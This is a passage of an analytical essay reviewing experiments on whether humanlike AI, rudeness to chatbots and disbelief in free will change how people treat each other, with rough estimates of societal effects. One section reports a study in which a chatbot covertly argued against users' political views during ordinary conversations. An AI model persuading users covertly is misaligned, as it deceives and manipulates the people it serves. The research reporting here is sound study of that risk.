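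In two of these experiments, participants also rated a machine and a person on a scale from 0 (a pure object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mentally and emotionally mature human). Readers of the article about empathetic AI rated AI 41 and a random stranger 78. Readers of the other article rated AI 27 and the stranger 83, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations in the stranger's rating. In the customer service experiment, people who read about the sensitive assistant rated a human operator 84, and the others rated the operator 88 (*d* = 0.23). The top of this scale describes maturity, though, so someone who thinks many strangers are childish would rate them below 100 without seeing them as objects.

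The results all point the same way, but none of the experiments measured anything close to cruelty. Participants gave opinions about imaginary workers, pledged points they might never receive, chose a gift card they would probably never win, or decided what to do with 25 cents. Everyone took part in a single session, and Kim and McGill claim only that brief exposure changes attitudes and behavior "at least transiently". *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, a summary from Kim's university, LSE, quotes a stronger claim by Kim, that humanlike AI "can quietly reshape how we see and treat one another". That is a prediction about long-term use, which the experiments did not measure.

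Some of the texts also differed in ways unrelated to the machine's mind. In the customer service experiment, the comparison text said that customers would not have to repeat themselves when connected to a human operator. This may have reminded readers of the operators shortly before giving them the chance to help those operators. The article praising AI's emotional skills may also have made readers warmer toward technology companies, including Amazon.

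By Kim and McGill's own statistics, assimilation seems to explain only part of the effect. In the robot experiment, the extra mind people saw in the dancing robot accounted for about 0.15 of the 0.40-point difference in support for the harsh plans. In the gift card experiment with 280 people, the full chain from seeing AI as more human, to seeing people as less human, to choosing Amazon accounted for less than a tenth of the effect. Quick ratings are noisy, which makes such shares look smaller than they are, but other causes may also contribute.

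All six of these experiments succeeded, which is also a little surprising. If the true effects were exactly as large as reported, all six would reach significance only about one time in nine. Luck could explain this, and so could unreported failures, although preregistration makes unreported failures less likely. Either way, the true effects would probably be smaller than reported. No outside team appears to have repeated the experiments. The evidence that disbelief in free will causes cheating also began with one team's consistent results, and larger studies by other researchers did not support it.

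### When the effect reversed or disappeared

Kim and McGill also looked for conditions in which a humanlike machine would not lower people's opinion of each other. In one experiment, 451 people watched the dancing or the parkour video. They then imagined a stranger on the street and rated eight statements about that person, such as that the stranger would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot" or would lack self-restraint. Higher scores meant seeing the stranger as less human. As expected, those who had watched the dancing scored higher (3.32 against 2.99, *d* = 0.32).

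Half of the participants had read an extra paragraph saying that Atlas could see infrared and X-rays and find people through thick walls. Among them the result reversed, and those who had seen the dance scored lower (2.83 against 3.16, *d* = −0.37). Kim and McGill explain this as a contrast effect, because a robot with X-ray vision is too unlike a person to count as an example of one. People instead use it as a standard of comparison, much as they rate themselves less athletic after thinking about Michael Jordan. In a separate test with 308 people, the extra paragraph did not change how much mind they saw in the robot, which fits this explanation.

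It is unclear which of the two results applies to today's chatbots. They talk like people, but they can answer questions on almost any subject within seconds, which no person can do. If that ability makes them seem as alien as a robot with X-ray vision, talking to them could improve people's opinion of each other.

The effect also depended on what kind of mind the machine seemed to have. In another experiment, 651 people read about one of three fictional services: a virtual therapist that responds to emotions, a program that diagnoses illness from brain scans, or a program that summarizes questionnaires. People who read about the therapist rated a stranger as slightly less human than the other two groups did (by about 0.2 standard deviations). Reading about the diagnostic program did not lower the ratings, although participants thought it was more able to think and plan than the questionnaire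 program. The therapist group saw the stranger as colder and shallower (mechanistic dehumanization), but not reliably as less refined or less self-controlled.

A high score on the dehumanization scale may only mean that the rater thinks badly of people, an objection Brennan and colleagues raised about similar scales. Kim and McGill checked for this in their first experiment and found that the dance did not worsen attitudes toward humans in general. But that experiment did not include the dehumanization scale, so it cannot show that the scale measures something other than a low opinion of people.

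### What this suggests about calling AI mere mechanism

In these experiments, people treated others worse after they attributed more feeling to a machine. A mechanistic framing encourages people to attribute less feeling to machines, so it might protect them from this effect. This is an inference, because Kim and McGill did not set out to test mechanistic descriptions.

Their first gift card experiment comes closest to a test. The comparison group read that AI's empathetic responses are "algorithmically generated and lack genuine emotional understanding". They rated strangers as more human than participants who read about empathetic AI did, and fewer of them chose the Amazon card. But no group read an article unrelated to AI, so the mechanistic article may have improved people's opinion of each other, or the article about empathetic AI may have lowered it while the mechanistic one had no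 effect.

Any protection from describing the machines as mechanisms would probably be small. Even after reading about or watching the more humanlike machines, participants rated the machines' capacity for feeling between about 1.7 and 2.7 out of 7, so a mechanistic description could not lower the ratings much further. When Chen and colleagues explained to people that chatbots predict the next word, people did not attribute less mind to the chatbots.

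Describing chatbots as mindless could also do harm rather than protect if listeners apply the description to people. On Kim and McGill's account, a machine lowers people's opinion of each other when it seems similar enough to count as an example of a person but still has much less mind. Hearing that chatbots are mindless and that people are no different supplies both conditions, whereas hearing only the first claim supports a contrast between people and machines.

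### Whether rudeness to a chatbot carries over to people

Kim and McGill's participants watched machines or read about them, but many people now talk to chatbots every day, and some insult them. Guingrich and Graziano argue in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024) that these interactions could affect how people treat each other, whether or not chatbots are conscious. People make sense of one another with schemas, or mental models of other minds. If a chatbot activates the same schema as a person does, habits formed with the chatbot can carry over to people.

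Guingrich and Graziano describe two ways that talking to a chatbot could change how someone treats people. A man who berates a chatbot when he is angry might feel relief and be gentler with his family. Or, because the chatbot never responds angrily, he might get used to lashing out and start doing it to people. Good behavior, such as talking openly about feelings, could carry over in the same way.

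Some designers have proposed letting people vent aggression on machines. Luria and colleagues built a cushion that vibrates when someone pokes it with a sharp tool, and suggested a humanlike robot that would react to pain as people threw knives at it. Guingrich and Graziano reply that, according to research on anger, venting does not reduce later aggression and can increase it. They also cite a study that followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. Children who gave the device loud commands sometimes used the same aggressive tone with friends and family. One parent said her son shouted when she didn't listen, because he expected her to respond to shouting as the device did. This is suggestive, but the study had no comparison group, so the children might have shouted at their families without the device.

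*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) takes a more skeptical view. An insult to an AI assistant does not hurt the assistant, so it matters only if it harms someone indirectly, for instance by making users ruder to real people. The evidence for that is unclear. Adults may be able to treat chatbots and people differently, just as a driver can swear at a broken-down car without becoming ruder to passengers. The usual reply is that people treat a chatbot more like a person because, unlike a car, it imitates human intelligence.

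If this reply is right, thinking of AI as mechanism should weaken the carry-over, because someone who thinks a chatbot only calculates has less reason to apply the schema for a person to it. But Guingrich and Graziano do not recommend persuading users that AI is mindless. They would rather companies designed AI to discourage abuse, as when Siri began answering a sexist insult with "I will not respond to that."

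Guingrich and Graziano's theory also differs from Kim and McGill's in treating friendly conversations with a humanlike chatbot as good practice for being kind to people. According to Kim and McGill, such conversations could make people seem less human, however kind the user is.

### Experiments on conduct after using AI

The most direct test of rudeness is in *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026). American employees with supervisory duties worked on two tasks with ChatGPT, randomly assigned to praise it, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral. Each then wrote an email, without AI, to an imaginary subordinate who had admitted forgetting an important testing step for a newly released product. Raters who did not know which group each writer belonged to assessed the 151 emails in the analysis.

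People who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more negative emails than those who had praised it (2.21 against 1.38 on a five-point scale, or about 0.7 standard deviations). Their emails were also more hostile and expressed more disappointment. But Bernays and colleagues report no difference between the blame group and the neutral group, or between the anger group and any other. The difference may have arisen because praising ChatGPT made people kinder, while blaming it had no effect. The researchers also told participants which emotion to express, so some may have kept the same tone in their emails because they thought the study called for it.

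In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,261 people to spend two and a half minutes writing a funny photo caption with the language model GPT-4. Half of them thought their partner was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated the same caption, "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant. Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated it 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations lower. They had also been more demanding toward their partner, and Tey and colleagues think this attitude carried over to the ratings. The effect is about as large as those in Kim and McGill's studies, but the only harm was a slightly lower rating for a caption.

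*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two much larger preregistered experiments, with 4,171 people in total. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by being selfish, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. The partner was always a simple program, but half of the participants thought it was human. Participants then played ten rounds with a human partner.

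Those who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the new person. The effect in the second experiment would lower a 50 per cent chance of cooperating to about 43 per cent. The first experiment found a larger drop, but people in it who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their human partner was a bot too, a difference that the second experiment removed. Participants also felt less empathy for a partner as soon as they learned that it was a bot, and this explained part of the later drop in cooperation.

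The size of the drop is uncertain because Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how people had played in the first game, which the label had already affected. They also had no group that played only the second game, so the difference may have arisen because playing with a supposed human raised cooperation rather than because playing with a bot lowered it.

People whose first partner had always cooperated, or had copied their own previous move, cooperated more with the next person, at least in the early rounds. The effect was similar whether they thought the first partner was a bot or a human. This supports Guingrich and Graziano's hope that well-behaved AI could encourage good behavior.

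The effect of the label counts against the idea that a mechanistic framing protects people. If people become less cooperative because they feel no empathy for a bot, stressing that it is only a machine could make them even less cooperative. But Harrell and Traeger compared a bot with a person, while Kim and McGill compared more and less humanlike machines, so both results could be true.

An experiment could test both possibilities. Some participants would read that chatbots understand feelings, some that chatbots only predict words, some that chatbots only predict words and people are no different, and some about an unrelated subject. Half of each group would then work with a chatbot and half would work alone. Everyone would then divide real money with a stranger in what looked like a separate study. If a mechanistic framing protects people, those who read it should be more generous than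 those who read that chatbots understand feelings, and at least as generous as those who read about the unrelated subject. If it harms them through lost empathy, the harm should appear mainly among those who worked with the chatbot. Detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between any two of the eight groups would take about 250 people per group.

A single session cannot show the effects of daily chatbot use. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (which includes how people feel about their relationships), or how they thought the daily task had affected their dealings with others.

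Chatbot users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had helped their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. Kim and McGill's results would suggest the opposite, but people who enjoy a chatbot may both see it as more human and rate its effects more favorably. These users scored no differently from the others on the separate social health questionnaire. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 or more, roughly twice the size of most effects in the single-session experiments. It also relied on participants' own reports about their relationships, and nobody asked their families and friends how they had been treated.

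## How large an effect on society could be

Nobody has measured what happens to a society when more of its members come to see the mind as a mechanism. But experiments and surveys offer a number, or at least a limit, for most links in the chain from a message to conduct, and multiplying them gives a rough estimate:

change in conduct = belief shift × slope × share of people reached × share of the shift that lasts

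The belief shift is how far a message lowers belief in free will, in standard deviations. The slope is how much worse people behave, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of belief they lose. At a slope of 0.1, a person whose belief falls by one standard deviation becomes 0.1 standard deviations more inclined to cheat. The last two factors are fractions, so they can only reduce the result.

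To turn this into a number of cheaters, suppose people's inclination to cheat follows a bell curve, and the most inclined 20 per cent cheat when they get the chance. If everyone becomes slightly more inclined to cheat, the people just below the cut-off start cheating too. Near that point, each increase of a hundredth of a standard deviation adds about 0.28 percentage points to the share of people who cheat. The 20 per cent is an assumption, and so is the slope of 0.1 in the cases below.

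### Three worked cases

The first case is a single message against free will. In the pooled experiments, such messages lowered belief in free will by 0.18 standard deviations when the comparison group read something neutral, and by 0.29 across all comparisons. If the message reached everyone, its effect never faded, and conduct worsened by 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of lost belief, conduct would worsen by 0.018 standard deviations, and at most by 0.029. The share of people who cheat would rise from 20 per cent to between 20.5 and 20.8 per cent.

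Those assumptions are generous. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that about 60 per cent of one shift in opinion remained three weeks later. If the message reaches half the population and 60 per cent of its effect lasts, cheating rises by 0.15 percentage points, or three people in two thousand. Even 60 per cent may be too high for belief in free will, since Genschow and colleagues found no lasting shift when participants could not connect the later questions with the text.

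The second case is a deep cultural change that lowers belief in free will by a full standard deviation. The average person's belief would then be weaker than that of 84 per cent of people now. With the same slope, the share who cheat would rise from 20 to about 23 per cent. In a country with 50 million adults, nearly 1.5 million more people would cheat if they had the chance.

In the third case, the slope is zero. People may change their minds about free will completely, and they still behave as before.

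| Case | Belief shift | Slope | Share reached | Share lasting | Change in conduct | Cheaters per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message, at its strongest | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.018 to 0.029 | 205 to 208 |
| One message, partly heard and partly forgotten | 0.18 | 0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.005 | 201 or 202 |
| Deep cultural change | 1.0 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.1 | 229 |
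| Belief does not affect conduct | any | 0 | any | any | 0 | 200 |

A change of one standard deviation is large, but a similar one may have happened before. According to figures that Vohs and Schooler cited, Americans' belief that outside forces control their lives rose by more than three quarters of a standard deviation over a few decades, while admitted use of cheat sheets rose by 34 percentage points. At a slope of 0.1, that shift in belief would account for less than 3 of those points, so either the slope is far steeper or other things caused nearly all of the rise in admitted cheating.

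### How strongly belief could guide conduct

The failed replications are better evidence about the effects of the messages than about the effects of the beliefs. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether heat disturbs sleep, but her heater warms the bedroom by only a tenth of a degree. If people sleep as well as before, she can conclude that the heater doesn't disturb sleep, but she has learned little about whether heat does.

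In Study 5 of *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, the largest of the cheating experiments, the statements lowered belief in free will by only 0.15 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure. The data are consistent with a rise in cheating of up to about 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by 0.29 and by 0.15 gives slopes of about 0.2 and 0.4, so Study 5 alone cannot exclude a slope two to four times the one assumed above.

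Adding more replications helps less than one might expect. Five of them reported both the shift in belief and the change in cheating. Pooling these five, with more weight on the larger ones, gives an upper limit of about 0.02 on extra cheating. But their messages lowered belief by only about 0.09 on average, so a slope of nearly 0.25 is still possible. At that slope, the deep cultural change would raise cheating from 20 to about 28 per cent. This limit is rough because it treats the small shift in belief as exactly known.

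The limit may also be too low, because scores in Study 5 depended mostly on how good people were at the questions. A rise of 0.06 standard deviations is a fifth of a question per person. Everyone could have exaggerated a little, or four more people in every hundred could each have claimed five more correct answers than they got. So the replications are good evidence that reading an article or a set of statements does no noticeable harm, but much weaker evidence about a society that has lost the belief.

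Surveys avoid the problem of weak messages, because people already differ widely in what they believe. In the studies by Crone and Levy, people one standard deviation lower in belief in free will reported die rolls only 0.03 standard deviations luckier, with an upper limit of 0.11. But most of the variation in reported rolls is chance, which hides part of any link with dishonesty. If a fifth of the players lied and always claimed the best roll, the link with dishonesty itself would be about two and a half times as strong, or roughly 0.08, which is close to the assumed slope.

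Such a correlation measures the effect of belief only if no other factor produces or hides it, so a slope of 0.1 is a working guess. Two other kinds of evidence suggest that this guess is more likely too high than too low.

#### Beliefs and attitudes in 46 countries

*Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment* (Martin, Rigoni and Vohs, 2017) used data from the World Values Survey, which interviewed 65,111 adults in 46 countries between 2005 and 2009. Respondents answered one question about how much freedom of choice and control people have over their lives, and another about whether fate determines everything or people shape their own fate. They also rated how justifiable it is to cheat on taxes, claim benefits falsely, avoid paying a fare or accept a bribe.

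People who believed more in free will disapproved of these acts slightly more. The published coefficient of 0.09 means that people two standard deviations apart in belief differed by 0.09 points on a ten-point scale. The other coefficients imply that disapproval had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the slope in the sense used here is about 0.03. The slope was about 0.06 in countries with honest and accountable governments, such as Japan and Chile. There was no reliable link in countries with corrupt governments, such as Moldova and Rwanda.

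Martin and colleagues think that where corruption is normal, people see cheating as a sensible strategy, whatever they believe about choice. People in countries two standard deviations higher on the index of honest government also disapproved of cheating by 0.34 points more, nearly four times the difference associated with beliefs about choice.

The two questions about free will hardly measured the same thing, which can make a real link look weaker than it is. When Martin and colleagues analyzed them separately, the question about choice and control predicted disapproval, but the question about fate did not. This is a problem for the theory, because a person's answer to the first question depends partly on money, health and how free the country is. Someone with a secure job may feel in control of her life and also see no need to dodge a fare.

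A survey cannot show that belief in free will changes people's moral attitudes, though Martin and colleagues write that their findings "confirm causal conclusions from experimental research". Later in the article they concede that moral attitudes might shape belief in free will instead. Belief in free will was more clearly linked to views on punishment. People whose belief was two standard deviations higher scored 0.26 points higher on whether severe punishment of criminals is essential to democracy, and this held in well-governed and badly governed countries alike. If belief in free will affects anything on the scale of a society, it may affect how people want to treat offenders more than how honest they are.

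#### Whether ethicists behave better

People can also disapprove of fare-dodging and still not pay the fare. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared ethics professors with other philosophers on 17 measures, such as whether they voted, answered emails from students, paid conference fees and let doors slam during talks. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8 per cent of observations and other philosophers in 21.1 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points fewer violations by ethicists to 0.8 points more. Academic ethics books were also more likely to be missing from libraries than other philosophy books (8.5 against 5.7 per cent).

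*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports a survey in which 60 per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the others. The two groups differed by 41 points in opinion but by only 8 points in reported behaviour, and the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

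Across the measures in the survey, professors' moral views about acts such as voting or giving to charity had a correlation of about 0.2 with whether they did those things, in all three groups. A belief about free will affects conduct less directly, because it has to change a person's view of cheating before that view can change whether she cheats. If the first step has a slope of 0.03 to 0.06, as in the survey of 46 countries, and the second a slope of 0.2, the combined slope is about 0.01, a tenth of the one assumed in the worked cases. On this estimate, even the deep cultural change would add only about 0.3 percentage points to a cheating rate of 20 per cent.

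This calculation leaves out one way the belief could affect behavior. A person might still disapprove of fare-dodging but excuse herself when she does it, because she thinks she could not have done otherwise. Her moral views would not change, so the survey would not detect this effect. But if people set aside their general beliefs about free will when they judge a particular wrongdoer, as Monroe and colleagues argue, they may do the same when they judge themselves.

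The comparison with ethicists is also only an analogy, since they study morality and few of them have given up belief in free will as a result. One research group collected all the data, mostly on small courtesies and duties. Schwitzgebel and Rust say their findings do not show that moral reflection is powerless. But if years of professional reflection on ethics do not visibly change whether people answer emails, coming to believe that minds are mere mechanism seems unlikely to change behavior much more.

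### How much people take in outside an experiment

An experimenter can make sure that everyone reads the message, but in ordinary life many people never hear an idea, and others hear it only in passing. Velez and colleagues measured how much difference this makes, using a chatbot that tried to change people's views on a political question.

Researchers built a chatbot and had registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's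 view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Measured as votes on a proposal for $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted about 1 person in 100 and the open conversation about 21 in 100.

One reason for the gap is that the chatbot often did not make its covert argument. Velez and colleagues had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings, but the chatbot still raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never heard about it. Even those who did hear an argument moved by only about 0.07, a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation.

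Repeated persuasion did not help much either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but their opinions did not change more.

The figure for how much of a shift lasts comes from a side experiment in which the chatbot presented social media favorably to people asked to discuss it. Their opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101 standard deviations.

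A remark that a chatbot is "just predicting the next word" resembles the covert arguments because it is brief and people hear it while thinking about something else. If such remarks lowered belief in free will by 0.034 over two months, a slope of 0.1 would give a change in conduct of 0.0034 standard deviations, or about one extra cheater per thousand people. The true figure is probably lower, because the remark is about machines and listeners would first have to apply it to themselves. If everyone instead had one long conversation with an AI system that openly argued that human minds are only machines, and opinion moved by 0.36 with 60 per cent of the shift lasting, cheating would rise by about 0.6 percentage points.

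Opinion about a policy is only a rough guide to belief about minds. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it. Belief in free will may be harder to change, since people feel they make choices every day and many religions teach that they are responsible for them. It may also be easier to change in some ways, because few people have heard the case against it. And people hear about mechanism from teachers, journalists and friends as well as from a chatbot, so they may not discount it as they would discount someone they noticed was trying to persuade them.

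The outcomes also differ, because supporting a policy is close to voting for it, while a belief about minds leads to no particular act. Participants also answered the questions about basic income right after the open conversation, when they knew quite well what the chatbot had been trying to persuade them of. The 0.36 may therefore be partly a demand effect, and so may the shifts in belief in free will.

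The closest thing to a test of long exposure to the idea that minds are mere mechanism is the ten-week neuroscience course that Shariff and colleagues studied. It did not reliably make students more lenient than a geography course did, and nobody measured whether it made them less honest.

### What an hour in the laboratory leaves out

The worked cases use figures from short experiments, which probably exaggerate the danger. Participants may overstate their change in belief to match what they think the experimenters expect. The cheating tasks also remove the usual reasons to be honest, because nobody can find out who cheated. Outside the laboratory, a ticket inspector may come round, a colleague may notice the missing money, and most people care what their friends would think. Someone who has stopped believing in free will dislikes fines and embarrassment as much as before, so these pressures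 still affect her.

Habit also limits the effect. A man who has bought a ticket every morning for twenty years doesn't decide each day whether to be honest, so he has little reason to consult his view of the mind. People given an unfamiliar test with an envelope of coins have to make a new decision, which a recent message is more likely to influence.

But being watched could also increase the effect, as Crone and Levy pointed out, because it gives people a reason to use the excuse that they could not help what they did. A person who would never steal from an envelope might still tell her husband that she could not help shouting at him.

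Other omissions could make the experiments understate the danger. Participants hear the message once, as adults, after parents and teachers have spent years holding them responsible. A child who grew up hearing that nobody is responsible for anything might never form the habits that protect adults from the message's effects. Testing this in an experiment would be unethical, and the closest historical case, the Calvinists, suggests that parents who accept such a doctrine still hold their children responsible. Decades of repetition might also have a larger effect than Velez and colleagues found in eight weeks.

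The estimate also assumes that institutions stay the same, which could be its largest error. A few hundred judges and legislators who gave up the idea of desert could change sentencing for millions of people, whatever those millions had heard or believed. Greene and Cohen expect such a change to make punishment more humane, while Smilansky expects it to remove a protection for the innocent. The survey of 46 countries gives some reason to think institutions matter, since disapproval of cheating was more closely associated with the quality of government than with belief in free will. But it does not estimate how a legal system without desert would affect conduct, and no country has tried one.

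Cheating can spread as well. Martin and colleagues cite research by Gächter and Schulz, who found that people from countries with more fraud and corruption were more likely to cheat in a laboratory task. Suppose also that each extra point of cheating in a society makes its members half a point more likely to cheat. The 3 points from the deep cultural change would then lead to another 1.5, then 0.75, and so on, up to a total of 6. A single message at its strongest would add 1 to 1.6 points instead of 0.5 to 0.8. But if the slope is zero, there is no extra cheating to spread.
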